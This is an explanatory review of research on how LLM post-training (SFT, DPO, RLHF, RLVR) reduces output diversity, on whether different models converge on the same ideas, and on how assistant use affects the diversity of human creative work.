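GX-Chen and colleagues make the broadest claim, that the usual settings make a concentrated model the goal of training. Diversity collapse is often attributed to the direction of the KL divergence. When the divergence is measured over the trained model's own answers, as in RLHF, it is commonly thought to be "mode seeking", which means the model settles on one cluster of good answers and leaves out the others, whereas measuring it over examples from a target distribution, as in SFT, is thought to make the model cover all the clusters. Lambert also presents this contrast.

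GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the intuition comes from simple distributions that can't take the shape of the target. A bell curve can't match a target with two peaks, so it has to settle on one or stretch over both. A large language model can match a target with many peaks, so what matters is whether the target, π*, has many peaks to begin with. They show that it often does not, for either of two reasons:

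- When rewards differ and β is small, the exponential puts nearly all the probability on the answers with the highest reward.
- When good answers have equal rewards, π* keeps the reference model's ratio between them whatever β is. An answer that was rare before training stays rare compared with the others.

Equal rewards are typical of RLVR, where every correct solution usually scores 1, but this case isn't really a loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target "multimodal" only if all high-reward answers have a high probability. If the reference model gives two correct answers in a ratio of 99 to 1 and training leaves that ratio unchanged, the target fails this test. The result shows that training won't make a model's rare good answers highly probable, which is a weaker claim than saying it suppresses them.

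Their experiments suggest that the formula doesn't fully explain what happens in training. In one, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Under the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs came to produce a single number. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favoured. At the exact optimum, however, the two numbers would have kept their original ratio, so a run that settled on 2 can't have been moving towards it. A plausible cause is that later training steps reinforced chance differences in what the model sampled early on.

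A more realistic test showed a much smaller effect. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests with a reward model, using two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Variety measured with embeddings fell from 0.220 to about 0.193. The average number of clearly distinct answers went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other, well within the margin of error. Either the training stopped far short of the optimum, or its target was much broader than the worst cases in the theory.

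### What changes in real training

These derivations all describe the end point of perfect training. Real training takes a limited number of steps, so no developer ends up with a ratio of 10⁴³ between two good answers. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the bias they describe but does not remove it, because training still moves the model towards a biased target.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses how the ratio between two outcomes changes during training, under idealized learning, and traces the pressure to collapse to the maximization of average reward. The KL penalty counteracts this pressure but doesn't remove it, so its strength needs careful tuning. Experiments by Dierking and colleagues are consistent with this analysis. They trained models towards one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism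 against collectivism. For the same number of steps, RLHF and DPO with a weaker penalty left the models less able to argue the opposite side when asked. However, the training data favoured one side by design, so these experiments can't show how much an ordinary mix of judgments would narrow a model.

The training steps can also concentrate a model in ways that the solution to the training objective does not. DPO lowers the probability of each rejected answer, and since probabilities must add up to 1, other answers gain. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), when a rejected answer is already very unlikely, lowering its probability further teaches the model little but can shift probability onto answers that were already likely. Even the answer that judges preferred can lose probability. This is called the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the model's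 confidence in most answers fell much faster under DPO than under SFT at the same learning rate, and attributes this to squeezing.

Some reinforcement learning has no KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues note that this was true of the last training stage of Olmo 3 Think. Without the penalty, any mixture of the highest-scoring answers is equally good under the objective, including one answer repeated every time. How much variety survives therefore depends on the details of training.

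SFT trains a model to match examples, without a reward or a β, so this mathematics doesn't apply to it. Dierking and colleagues point out that if each request has only one example answer, a model that fits the examples perfectly will give that answer every time. If the examples are varied, though, a good fit is varied too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's answers, which could end up more or less varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data. In practice, the narrowing can still be severe. Olmo 3 Think lost most of its variety during SFT, before preference tuning began.

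## Which stage of training narrows a model

The mathematics of preference tuning predicts some narrowing, but not how much of the narrowing in real assistants comes from that stage. To find out, researchers have to measure the variety of a model's output before and after each stage of training.

Early work suggested that RLHF was the stage that narrows a model. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared models trained with SFT alone to models that also had RLHF, on summarizing Reddit posts and following instructions. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 requests. RLHF substantially reduced the variety among answers to the same request, and on some measures it also made answers to different requests more alike. But it made the models better at handling requests unlike those in their training data, so developers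 had good reason to keep using it.

Murthy and colleagues likewise found less conceptual diversity in aligned models, for example in the colours they associated with words. But most of their comparison models had already been through SFT, as had Kirk and colleagues', so we can learn little from these results about the effect of SFT itself. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* gave an early sign that the stages differ. It distinguished variety in a model's next-word predictions from variety in its complete answers, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

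West and Potts asked a base model, Llama 3.1, and four tuned versions of it for a random whole number from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers from each. The tuned versions gave 7 far too often, and by a standard measure their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base model's. The version tuned only with SFT was the least skewed of the four. But 7 was also the base model's most common answer, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

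West and Potts also held four small poetry contests. Judges chose a base-model poem as the most original in every contest, but never as the most pleasant. Their overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation of 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08), which fits the idea that preference tuning rewards familiar text. However, the judges assessed the originality of individual poems, not how much a model's poems differ from one another.

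### Following Olmo 3 through its training

Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 of the checkpoints (saved models) that the developers of Olmo 3 released after each stage of training. Each had 7 billion parameters: the base model, three from the reasoning line (Think), three from the line that answers directly (Instruct), and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks included summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and contested questions about values. For each prompt, they drew 16 answers and calculated the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between them. They used the encoder mpnet, which showed no steady effect of length in Liu and Shu's tests, and checked that answer length did not explain the ranking of the models.

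| Model | Variety left, average of 15 tasks | Effective number of different stories out of 16 | Stories preferred to the base model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 6.9 | – |
| Think after SFT | 38% | 2.9 | 97% |
| Think after DPO | 34% | 2.6 | 98% |
| Think after RLVR | 38% | 2.6 | 97% |
| Instruct after SFT | 62% | 3.2 | 93% |
| Instruct after DPO | 39% | 2.8 | 97% |
| Instruct after RLVR | 34% | 2.6 | 97% |
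| RL-Zero (six models) | 93% | 6.7 to 7.0 | 49% to 55% |

In the Think line, SFT removed 62 percent of the base model's variety, and DPO removed another 4 percent, which RLVR then restored. In the Instruct line, SFT removed 38 percent, DPO 23 percent and RLVR 5 percent. RLVR applied directly to the base model preserved 93 percent of its variety.

Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, so the two SFT figures are not independent. Variety fell from 100 to 38 percent in the first round, then rose to 62 percent in the second. The first round used answers from two teacher models, while the second used about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including three generations of GPT. This is good evidence that the effect of SFT depends on the examples, but it isn't a clean experiment. The second set of examples also left out the written reasoning and added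 examples of software tools, and retraining a narrowed model might restore some variety whatever the data.

The size of a stage's effect also depends on how much variety is left when it begins. DPO removed 37 percent of the Instruct model's remaining variety, but only 11 percent of the Think model's. It might have removed much more from either model if it had come first. SFT accounts for most of the loss in the Think line partly because it came first. DPO does not always narrow a model. On grade-school mathematics problems, it raised the Instruct model's variety from 0.105 to 0.141.

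RL-Zero's 93 percent shows that RLVR can cause little narrowing, but not that developers can get an equally good assistant without losing variety. The RL-Zero models solved 50 to 61 percent of the grade-school problems on the first try, compared with 93 percent for Think. Their stories were about as good as the base model's, as expected, since nothing in their training rewarded good stories. They may have kept the base model's variety largely because they stayed similar to it.

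Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this format could itself make answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by switching the reasoning off. Variety stayed low on most tasks, and they conclude that the loss is in the model's weights and that changing the format does not recover it. That conclusion seems too strong for summaries. On the three summarization tasks, switching off reasoning raised the variety of the final Think model's summaries by 80 to 140 percent, although their quality fell sharply.

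### Better stories of fewer kinds

The stories come closest to the case of the ten writers. The base model's 16 stories for a prompt were about as varied as 6.9 completely different stories, compared with 2.6 for both final models. A judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's 97 percent of the time. Most of the improvement in quality and loss of variety had happened by the end of SFT. In the Instruct line, DPO then raised the win rate from 93 to 97 percent and reduced the effective number of different stories from 3.2 to 2.8.

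Another AI model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged quality, and it may favor familiar text, as people do. It also comes from the same family as some of Instruct's teacher models, but that can't fully explain Instruct's results, because Think learned from unrelated models and did equally well.

The wording of the stories became more varied while their content converged. The score for Think's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a measure that counts distinct strings of words. If training mainly narrowed style, we would expect roughly the opposite. But the measure also penalizes repetition within a story, and base models often repeat themselves, so some of the rise may only reflect less repetition by the tuned models.

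### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right answer?

Some loss of variety is harmless because it can come from making fewer mistakes. If a base model answers a mathematics problem 16 times and makes eight different mistakes, a model that makes none will give less varied but more useful answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety twice on six tasks whose answers a program can check, once across all answers and once across only the correct ones. If variety also falls among the correct answers, the model has genuinely narrowed.

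The genuine share was 83 percent on a test of following precise instructions, 57 to 64 percent on mathematics, 38 percent on one set of programming problems (MBPP) and less than 10 percent on another (HumanEval). These shares are rough, because the average scores that Karouzos and colleagues report for each task imply higher ones, about 70 percent for mathematics and 65 percent for MBPP. The HumanEval figure is especially uncertain because the base model solved so few problems. Its variety among correct answers could be measured only on problems it solved at least twice, which are probably the easy ones.

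Even where the narrowing is real, the base model may not have had much variety to lose. On grade-school mathematics, about 8.5 of the base model's 16 answers were correct, and their variety was equivalent to 1.7 completely different answers. The tuned models gave about 15 correct answers, with variety equivalent to 1.3 to 1.6 completely different answers.

This method needs answers that a program can check, so it can't be used to judge how many of the base model's 6.9 kinds of story were worth reading. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) take quality into account on more open-ended tasks. They find that, by this measure, preference-tuned models can be *more* diverse than base models and SFT-only models.

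Suppose a base model writes 16 stories with 12 different plots, but only three of the stories are readable, each with a different plot. A tuned model writes 16 readable stories with five plots. The base model produces more plots overall, but the tuned model produces more usable ones. The ten writers would presumably reject an unreadable story and ask again, so with the base model they would all choose from the same three plots.

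This doesn't contradict the finding that correct answers became more alike. The number of distinct good answers can rise because more of the answers are good, even if the good ones are closer together. The comparison also depends on the quality threshold. If ten of the base model's stories had been readable, it would have scored higher. A threshold based on the writing may also discard useful ideas, because a person who wants an idea rather than a finished text can use a badly written story with an interesting plot.

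### Did the base model already have these preferences?

According to Karouzos and colleagues, the training data determine when a model loses diversity. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) traces the loss to the base model, arguing that it already favours certain answers and that SFT reveals and strengthens these preferences but doesn't create them.

They started with 100 open-ended requests, drawing 50 answers to each from Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 models of two sizes. Answers were already similar after SFT:

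| Model | Average cosine after SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Most of the requests with the most uniform answers after SFT also had the most uniform answers after the later stages. Preference tuning therefore seems to have made answers more similar without much changing which requests had the most similar answers.

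These figures are weaker evidence about SFT than they seem, because the comparison includes no base model. If Schaeffer and colleagues' baseline of about 0.7 for answers with different ideas applies here, the Tulu models had hardly converged on ideas after SFT, and most of their convergence happened during DPO.

Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, then prompted it for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. In its answers, time was usually a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map. Across the five topics, the most common image appeared in 39 percent of answers on average. None of the 30 training metaphors was about these topics or used these images, so the model presumably learned to favour them in pretraining.

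Next, they added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When they added the model's existing favourite, that metaphor's average share rose from 39 to 69 percent. When they added the metaphor that had ranked sixth, it reached only 1 to 12 percent. They also tried metaphors from food, such as time as a sandwich that someone makes in the morning and eats at noon. The model adopted none of these, even after 14 passes through the training examples. After training on the sandwich metaphor, it still described time as a river in 48 percent of its answers.

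SFT can still introduce a new preference. The model adopted the sandwich metaphor when the training set contained five to seven copies of it. Those copies made up less than 1 percent of a small training set. Real SFT sets contain millions of examples, in which the phrases and plots a teacher model uses most may recur thousands of times. The experiment shows that strengthening a preference the model already has takes much less training than creating a strange one.

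Fortier and colleagues also got three base models to converge without further training. When the prompt was only the start of a metaphor, the models completed it in fairly varied ways. When the prompt opened with "Sure! Happy to help," as an assistant might, 87 percent of Llama's metaphors for time used a river, while 85 percent of Olmo's and 76 percent of Qwen's used a thief. Time was the extreme case. For the other four topics, the most common image accounted for 16 to 56 percent of answers.

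Including three well-known metaphors in the prompt as examples had a similar effect, and 99 percent of Llama's metaphors for time used either a river or a thief. This may show only that a model continues clichés with clichés. With three less conventional examples, the figure was 29 percent, and the remaining answers used 26 different images. So the base model could easily produce variety if the prompt suggested that variety was wanted.

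The "Happy to help" result has a different problem, because many recent base models were trained on a lot of web text written by assistants. A prompt that sounds like an assistant may therefore lead a base model to imitate existing assistants, including the metaphors they use most. In that case, the preference would come from pretraining, but it would also be a product of earlier models' alignment.

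### What would separate the two explanations

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the examples used in SFT cause the loss of diversity, developers should collect answers from more varied sources, as Karouzos and colleagues recommend. If SFT only brings out tendencies the base model already has, more varied examples may not help much, and the problem is harder to fix after pretraining.

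Neither explanation fits all of the evidence. The Think and Instruct lines had different SFT data but ended with nearly the same amount of variety, 38 and 34 percent. This counts against the view that data determine the outcome, and Karouzos and colleagues say that data affect when and how sharply variety falls but not the final level. But if SFT only revealed existing preferences, the favourites should stay the same. In Llama, the base model's favourites under the assistant-style prompt matched those after Fortier and colleagues' SFT for only two of the five topics, time and doubt. Nostalgia changed from a time machine to a photograph, language from a bridge to a map, and hope from a light to a compass. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model may have several competing favourites, and that the prompt or the training data select among them.

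Dierking and colleagues provide evidence that enough data can override a model's existing leaning. In their experiments on cultural values, models trained with SFT chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, even when they had initially leaned the other way. However, every training example pushed in the same direction, and both answers were already plausible outputs, so this was a much easier change than training a model to give an implausible answer.

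The most likely account is a mixture of the two. Pretraining makes some answers much easier to reach than others, and the later data determine how strongly the model concentrates on them and sometimes which one wins. Three experiments would help to settle how much each contributes:

- Train copies of one base model on the same requests, with answers from one teacher, from ten teachers, or from many people. If the data are responsible, variety should increase with the number of sources, and each copy should adopt its own teachers' favourites. If the preferences come from the base model, the copies should end up with similar favourites.
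- Repeat the prompting test on a base model whose pretraining text contains nothing written by AI assistants. Convergence would then have to come from human writing or from pretraining itself.
- Run DPO on models with equal variety but different SFT data, and then on the base model directly. This would separate the effect of DPO from the effect of coming second.

The two model lines that Karouzos and colleagues studied come closest to the first experiment, but the Instruct line started from the Think line's weights. Fortier and colleagues say they haven't tested broad changes in the SFT data.

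### Narrow defaults and lost steerability

All of these measurements come from repeating a single request that includes no details about the user, so they can't show whether a model that gives everyone the same answer by default would still adapt to what each user says. For example, an assistant could suggest a meat recipe to anyone who asks for dinner ideas, but switch to a vegan one when a user mentions being vegan.

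Dierking and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of loss. *Default collapse* means that a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the request doesn't specify any. *Steerability loss* means that the model becomes worse at adopting another perspective when a user explicitly asks for it. A model can have the first without the second. If the ten writers each describe their own interests, a model with only default collapse can still give them different plots, but one that has also lost steerability may give them all the same plot.

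In their experiments, one-sided training caused both losses, whether by SFT, DPO or RLHF. The models were easy to steer in either direction at first, but as training continued, they increasingly chose the trained side even when the prompt told them to follow the other one. The same happened on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training data. When the models answered in their own words, they stayed steerable for longer but eventually became harder to steer too.

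To check whether the models were refusing the instruction or had lost track of which answer went with which perspective, Dierking and colleagues asked them to identify the answer that expressed a given view. This ability declined at about the same rate as steerability, and outright refusal explained only a small share of the failures. After a small amount of training on identifying the matching answers, the affected Llama models recovered both abilities from near zero to over 90 percent, but mostly kept their one-sided defaults. This suggests that the earlier training had made the other perspective hard to reach but had not erased it.

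The training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiments can't show how much steerability current assistants have lost. They do show that the standard test of repeating one request could make a steerable model's suggestions to different users look more similar than they are. The same test would also not detect that a model had stopped responding to differences between users.

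## Whether different models give the same ideas

An assistant that gives all its users similar ideas reduces collective diversity less if competing assistants give different ideas. Suppose that ten writers are divided evenly among five assistants, and that each assistant only ever proposes one plot. If the assistants' plots all differ, the group still produces five plots, and only 5 of the 45 possible pairs of writers have matching plots. If all five assistants propose the same plot, all 45 pairs match.

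### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence that different models give the same ideas comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4 and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, 25 of which they describe in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0, and an OpenAI encoder turned the answers into embeddings.

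A single model's answers to the same request were usually very similar. For 79 percent of the combinations of one model and one request, the answers had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the two models. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a line of phone cases shared whole phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page word for word, but both come from Alibaba, so the match is little evidence about models from competing companies.

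Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 25 models' answers to each request, 1,250 in all, and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. They would all have come from one model if each model's ideas had been distinct from the others'.

The most famous example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and described them as two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

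### What the models compared time to

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues challenged this description. They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 mostly newer models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also examined 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared.

The two-cluster description failed on both sets. The two dimensions of a flat plot captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation in the embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran clustering methods on the full embeddings, they found more than two groups. They then labelled what each answer compared time to, without using the embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the new answers and 90.2 percent of the original ones. In the original set, a thief came second with 4.5 percent, and weaving appeared in only 3.3 percent. There were 144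 different images in total, or 78 without one model that replied with long lists of ideas.

Even with this correction, the models seem no more varied to someone who asks once. If two writers each took a random answer from the original set, there is about an 81 percent chance that both would get a river. The many rare images would mostly benefit a writer who asked repeatedly.

Of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, however, time produced the least varied answers within a model. When they sorted the metaphors by core idea, the most common idea for a topic made up 48 percent of the answers they could classify, on average, and the effective number of ideas was 3.3. That is still few for 15 models from three companies, but it is much more variety than in the metaphors for time, 90 percent of which used a river.

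### How similar are answers with different ideas?

Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those of random pairs of answers to *different* requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. One such pair might be an introduction to a made-up religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher.

Schaeffer and colleagues used a much stricter baseline of about 0.7, for pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. To identify these pairs, they grouped the answers by their embeddings for 50 requests. For 15 requests, they had a language model read 100 answers per request and label the core idea of each.

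| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by embeddings) | 0.72 | 32% |

A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't establish that two answers share an idea. But the stricter test still shows some convergence. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas.

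That ratio is rough because the 61 percent seems to describe averages, one for each model and request, whereas the 20 and 32 percent describe individual pairs. The 61 percent also comes from answers by the same model, so it is evidence of repetition within models rather than between them. To judge agreement between models, it is better to compare the averages of 0.71 to 0.82 with the baseline of 0.70 to 0.72. By that comparison, two models' answers range from about as similar as answers with different ideas to clearly more similar.

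The stricter baseline could also be too strict. It consists entirely of model-written answers, so any style the models share would raise the baseline and hide some of the convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no effect of style between answers to different requests, but they couldn't rule out an effect between answers on the same topic.

The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers has a similar problem. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models, so a count of eight indicates partial mixing. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people who each wrote 50 answers.

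Neither team had a usable set of human answers. A news item from the University of Washington's Allen School (2026) about Jiang and colleagues' best paper award suggested that ten people might come up with ten unique metaphors for time. That is a guess, and it may be a bad one, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. If most people would also say "river", the models are reproducing a human habit, not narrowing the range of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from online workers but excluded them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

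### Comparisons with people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and, for comparison, 102 people. In one test, participants list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. In another, they start with a given word, such as "snow", and write a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the one before. In the third, they name ten nouns that are as unrelated to each other as possible. For the main comparison, Wenger and Kenett kept seven models, each from a different developer, and measured the cosine distance between participants' answers, so higher numbers mean more variety.

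| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated nouns | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's. The models scored slightly higher on two of the tests and slightly lower on the word-chain test.

Differences in phrasing probably explain some of the gap on the first test. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the gap was half as large, with distances of 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. The ten-noun test is the most convincing of the three because every answer has the same number of words and no sentences that could reflect a shared style.

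Some of the human participants may have used AI, which is the problem that ruined Schaeffer and colleagues' attempt. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 people who had answered suspiciously fast or failed attention checks, and found broadly similar variety in human answers collected before chatbots were common. Secret AI use would also tend to make the human answers more alike, which would shrink the gap in variety between people and models.

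On the uses test, five models from Meta's Llama family had an average distance of 0.441, and models from different developers had an average of 0.445. On this evidence, adding a model from a second company gives hardly any more variety than adding a second model from the same company. But with so few models, the comparison had almost no statistical power to detect a difference. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* that the journal version of the study, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), found that models from the same company were more alike.

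The tests are closer to word games than to writing, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Moon, Green and Kushlev studied longer texts, measuring how many new ideas each additional essay added to a collection in an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays. Each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, and the difference grew as the collection did. Comparing only a handful of essays could therefore understate the difference across thousands of applicants.

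These essays all came from people or from GPT-4, so they don't show whether different companies' models give the same ideas. Applicants also write about their own lives, which a model has no information about unless someone provides it. Some of the difference might disappear if each applicant gave the model personal details.

### One-word answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the dispute over similarity scores by asking for answers so short that a program can check whether they are identical. It put 96 requests to 105 models from more than 20 developers, usually eight times each. Asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95 percent of the time. Asked to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. The most common answer made up at least 80 percent of the total for 28 of the 96 requests, and 58 percent for the median request.

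The models weren't just choosing common words. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in everyday frequency among the 122 words they picked. The one-word limit didn't cause the agreement on trees either, since "oak" was just as dominant when Parikh dropped the limit. Even when models didn't give the most common answer, their answers tended to match. Of the condiments they named other than ketchup, 91 percent were mustard.

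Parikh also compared the models with published records of what people say when asked to name members of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that could be compared.

It is less clear how much we can learn about ideas from this. "Name a tree" could reasonably mean "name a typical tree", and it matters little if everyone gets an oak. "Pick a word" is a better test because no word is the typical one, but picking a word is still very different from inventing a plot.

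The census also shows that some models' answers are closer to the rest of the group's than others. Parikh scored each model by how surprising its answers were given all the other models' answers, measured in bits. Each extra bit means that the answers were, on average, half as likely to come from the rest of the group. Models tuned by hobbyists or trained to play a character averaged 2.5 bits, compared with about 1.5 for models from the leading US companies. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, at 1.0. The best-known assistants are therefore among the models whose answers are most like the others'. A writer could get less common answers by choosing an obscure model, but much of that difference comes from randomness. When Parikh made the obscure models always take their most probable next word, their answers became more like those of the other models.

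### Which claims stand

The time metaphors do not fall into two clusters, and a similarity above 0.8 is not enough to show that two answers share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the conclusion that only changes to training can solve the problem, because simply rewording prompts increased measured variety. But by their own labels, the most common metaphor for time is the same across models from competing companies, and the average similarity within the newer models they tested was 0.805, in line with the original finding. The convergence that Jiang and colleagues reported is therefore real, though smaller than their baseline made it look.

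The claim that matters most for collective diversity is that ideas from a range of models vary less than ideas from a range of people. Jiang and colleagues had no data on this, so the criticism of their paper doesn't weaken the claim. Wenger and Kenett support it, as does Parikh. The two studies used different tasks, models and measures, so a single measurement error is unlikely to explain both results. The main gap is that none of these studies gave the same request for a story or a product idea to a matched group of people and to models from several companies, so the size of the difference on such tasks is unknown.

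Agreement between assistants also doesn't show that alignment caused it. Wenger told Dolan that most models learn from roughly the same internet text, which could make them alike before any assistant training, and the study included no base models. Parikh examined saved models from three open training pipelines and found that SFT moved them further towards the other models' answers than any other single stage. SFT may bring out preferences that base models already share, as Fortier and colleagues argue, or developers may train on answers written by other companies' models and so copy the answers those models give most often. Either way, a new competitor's model trained on the same web text and similar example answers would probably add little variety.

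## What happens to a group's ideas when people use an assistant

Similar suggestions reduce collective diversity only if people use them. To test whether this reduces diversity in practice, researchers randomly give some participants an assistant and compare how much the ideas vary within each group. A few experiments also vary the model's tuning, but the rest only compare having an assistant with not having one, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from alignment.

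### Stories with and without AI ideas

Doshi and Hauser recruited 293 people in the UK to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Ninety-five writers worked alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. The writers with access to GPT-4 couldn't change the prompt or copy and paste the ideas. About 88 percent of them asked for at least one idea, and those allowed up to five asked for 2.55 on average.

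Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Novelty meant how novel, original and rare a story seemed. Usefulness meant how well it suited the audience and how likely it was to become a published book.

| Change compared with unaided writers | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Rated novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Rated usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
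| Similarity to the group's other stories (100-point scale) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |
| The same rise, as a share of the range among unaided stories | 10.7% | 8.9% |

The percentages for novelty and usefulness are relative to the average ratings of the unaided stories. On the nine-point scale, five ideas raised novelty by 0.31 points and usefulness by 0.45.

The 10.7 percent figure is the 0.87-point increase divided by the range of the unaided stories' similarity scores, which was 8.10 points. It doesn't mean that the stories became 10.7 percent more alike. The range is a poor basis for comparison because it depends entirely on the two most extreme stories. Liu and Shu's reanalysis gives a better measure of the effect, 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations, which is moderate to large.

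Writers who had more ideas to choose from wrote higher-rated stories, but the stories were not noticeably more or less alike. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a short creativity test beforehand. With five ideas, their stories were rated 10.7 percent more novel and 11.5 percent more useful, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing. Writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ between the groups, so they did not notice the benefit or, presumably, the convergence.

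The stories in the AI groups were also about 5 percent more similar to the AI ideas than the unaided stories were. Doshi and Hauser conclude that writers anchored on the AI ideas they saw. They compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using AI but together they produce a narrower set of stories.

The effect could be smaller or larger in ordinary use than in the experiment. It could be smaller because every idea on a topic came from the same one-sentence prompt, so the suggestions were probably more alike than those that real users get by describing what they want. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), a later version of the story experiment, used ideas from persona prompts instead. The effect could be larger because real users can ask an assistant for the whole story, whereas Doshi and Hauser's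 writers had to write every sentence themselves. Doshi, Hauser and their co-authors later found in several other settings that individual work again improved while collective diversity fell, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*.

### Brainstorming with ChatGPT

Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, measured the variety within each person's list of ideas separately from the variety across people. Their 36 participants brainstormed with ChatGPT or with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with short, cryptic advice for getting unstuck. Each person's own ideas were about equally varied with either tool, but the ideas of different ChatGPT users were more alike than those of different card users. People also produced more ideas with ChatGPT, and more detailed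 ones, but felt less responsible for them.

The study was small and used a version of ChatGPT from early 2024 or before. It also had no group that worked without help, so some of the difference might come from the cards rather than from ChatGPT. Vague advice on randomly drawn cards might itself lead people to different ideas.

Larger experiments by Lee and Chung did include people without ChatGPT. Participants had to think of a gift, invent a toy from everyday objects or find a new use for a household item, and each person submitted one idea. Penn Today reports that ChatGPT users' ideas were more original and useful than those of people working unaided or with a search engine. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed the same ideas as sets in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*. HR Dive notes that the ChatGPT users' ideas were consistently less varied across five experiments.

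The clearest example came from a task to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine people who used ChatGPT independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Only 6 percent of the ChatGPT users' ideas were unique, compared with 100 percent in the group that didn't use it, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*.

Nine identical names are strong evidence because they don't depend on an encoder, a baseline or the length of the text. But the toy task is probably an extreme case. There are few obvious things to do with a brick and a fan, and ChatGPT seems to have suggested one of them far more often than the others. The 100 percent figure also depends on how broadly one defines an idea. If every toy that blows something over counted as the same idea, some of the human toys might have matched too.

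Many people also share search engines as a source, but a shared source doesn't necessarily make people's ideas alike. People who combined their own thoughts with web searches produced the widest range of ideas, according to Axios' *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap* (2025). A search returns a page of different results that the user still has to turn into an idea, whereas a chatbot can supply a finished toy with a name.

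Meincke and colleagues studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's, but still far less varied than people's. Terwiesch and colleagues found the same trend in product ideas from several generations of models. The effect on users may therefore be smaller with current assistants, but these experiments can't show by how much.

### Experiments that found no narrowing

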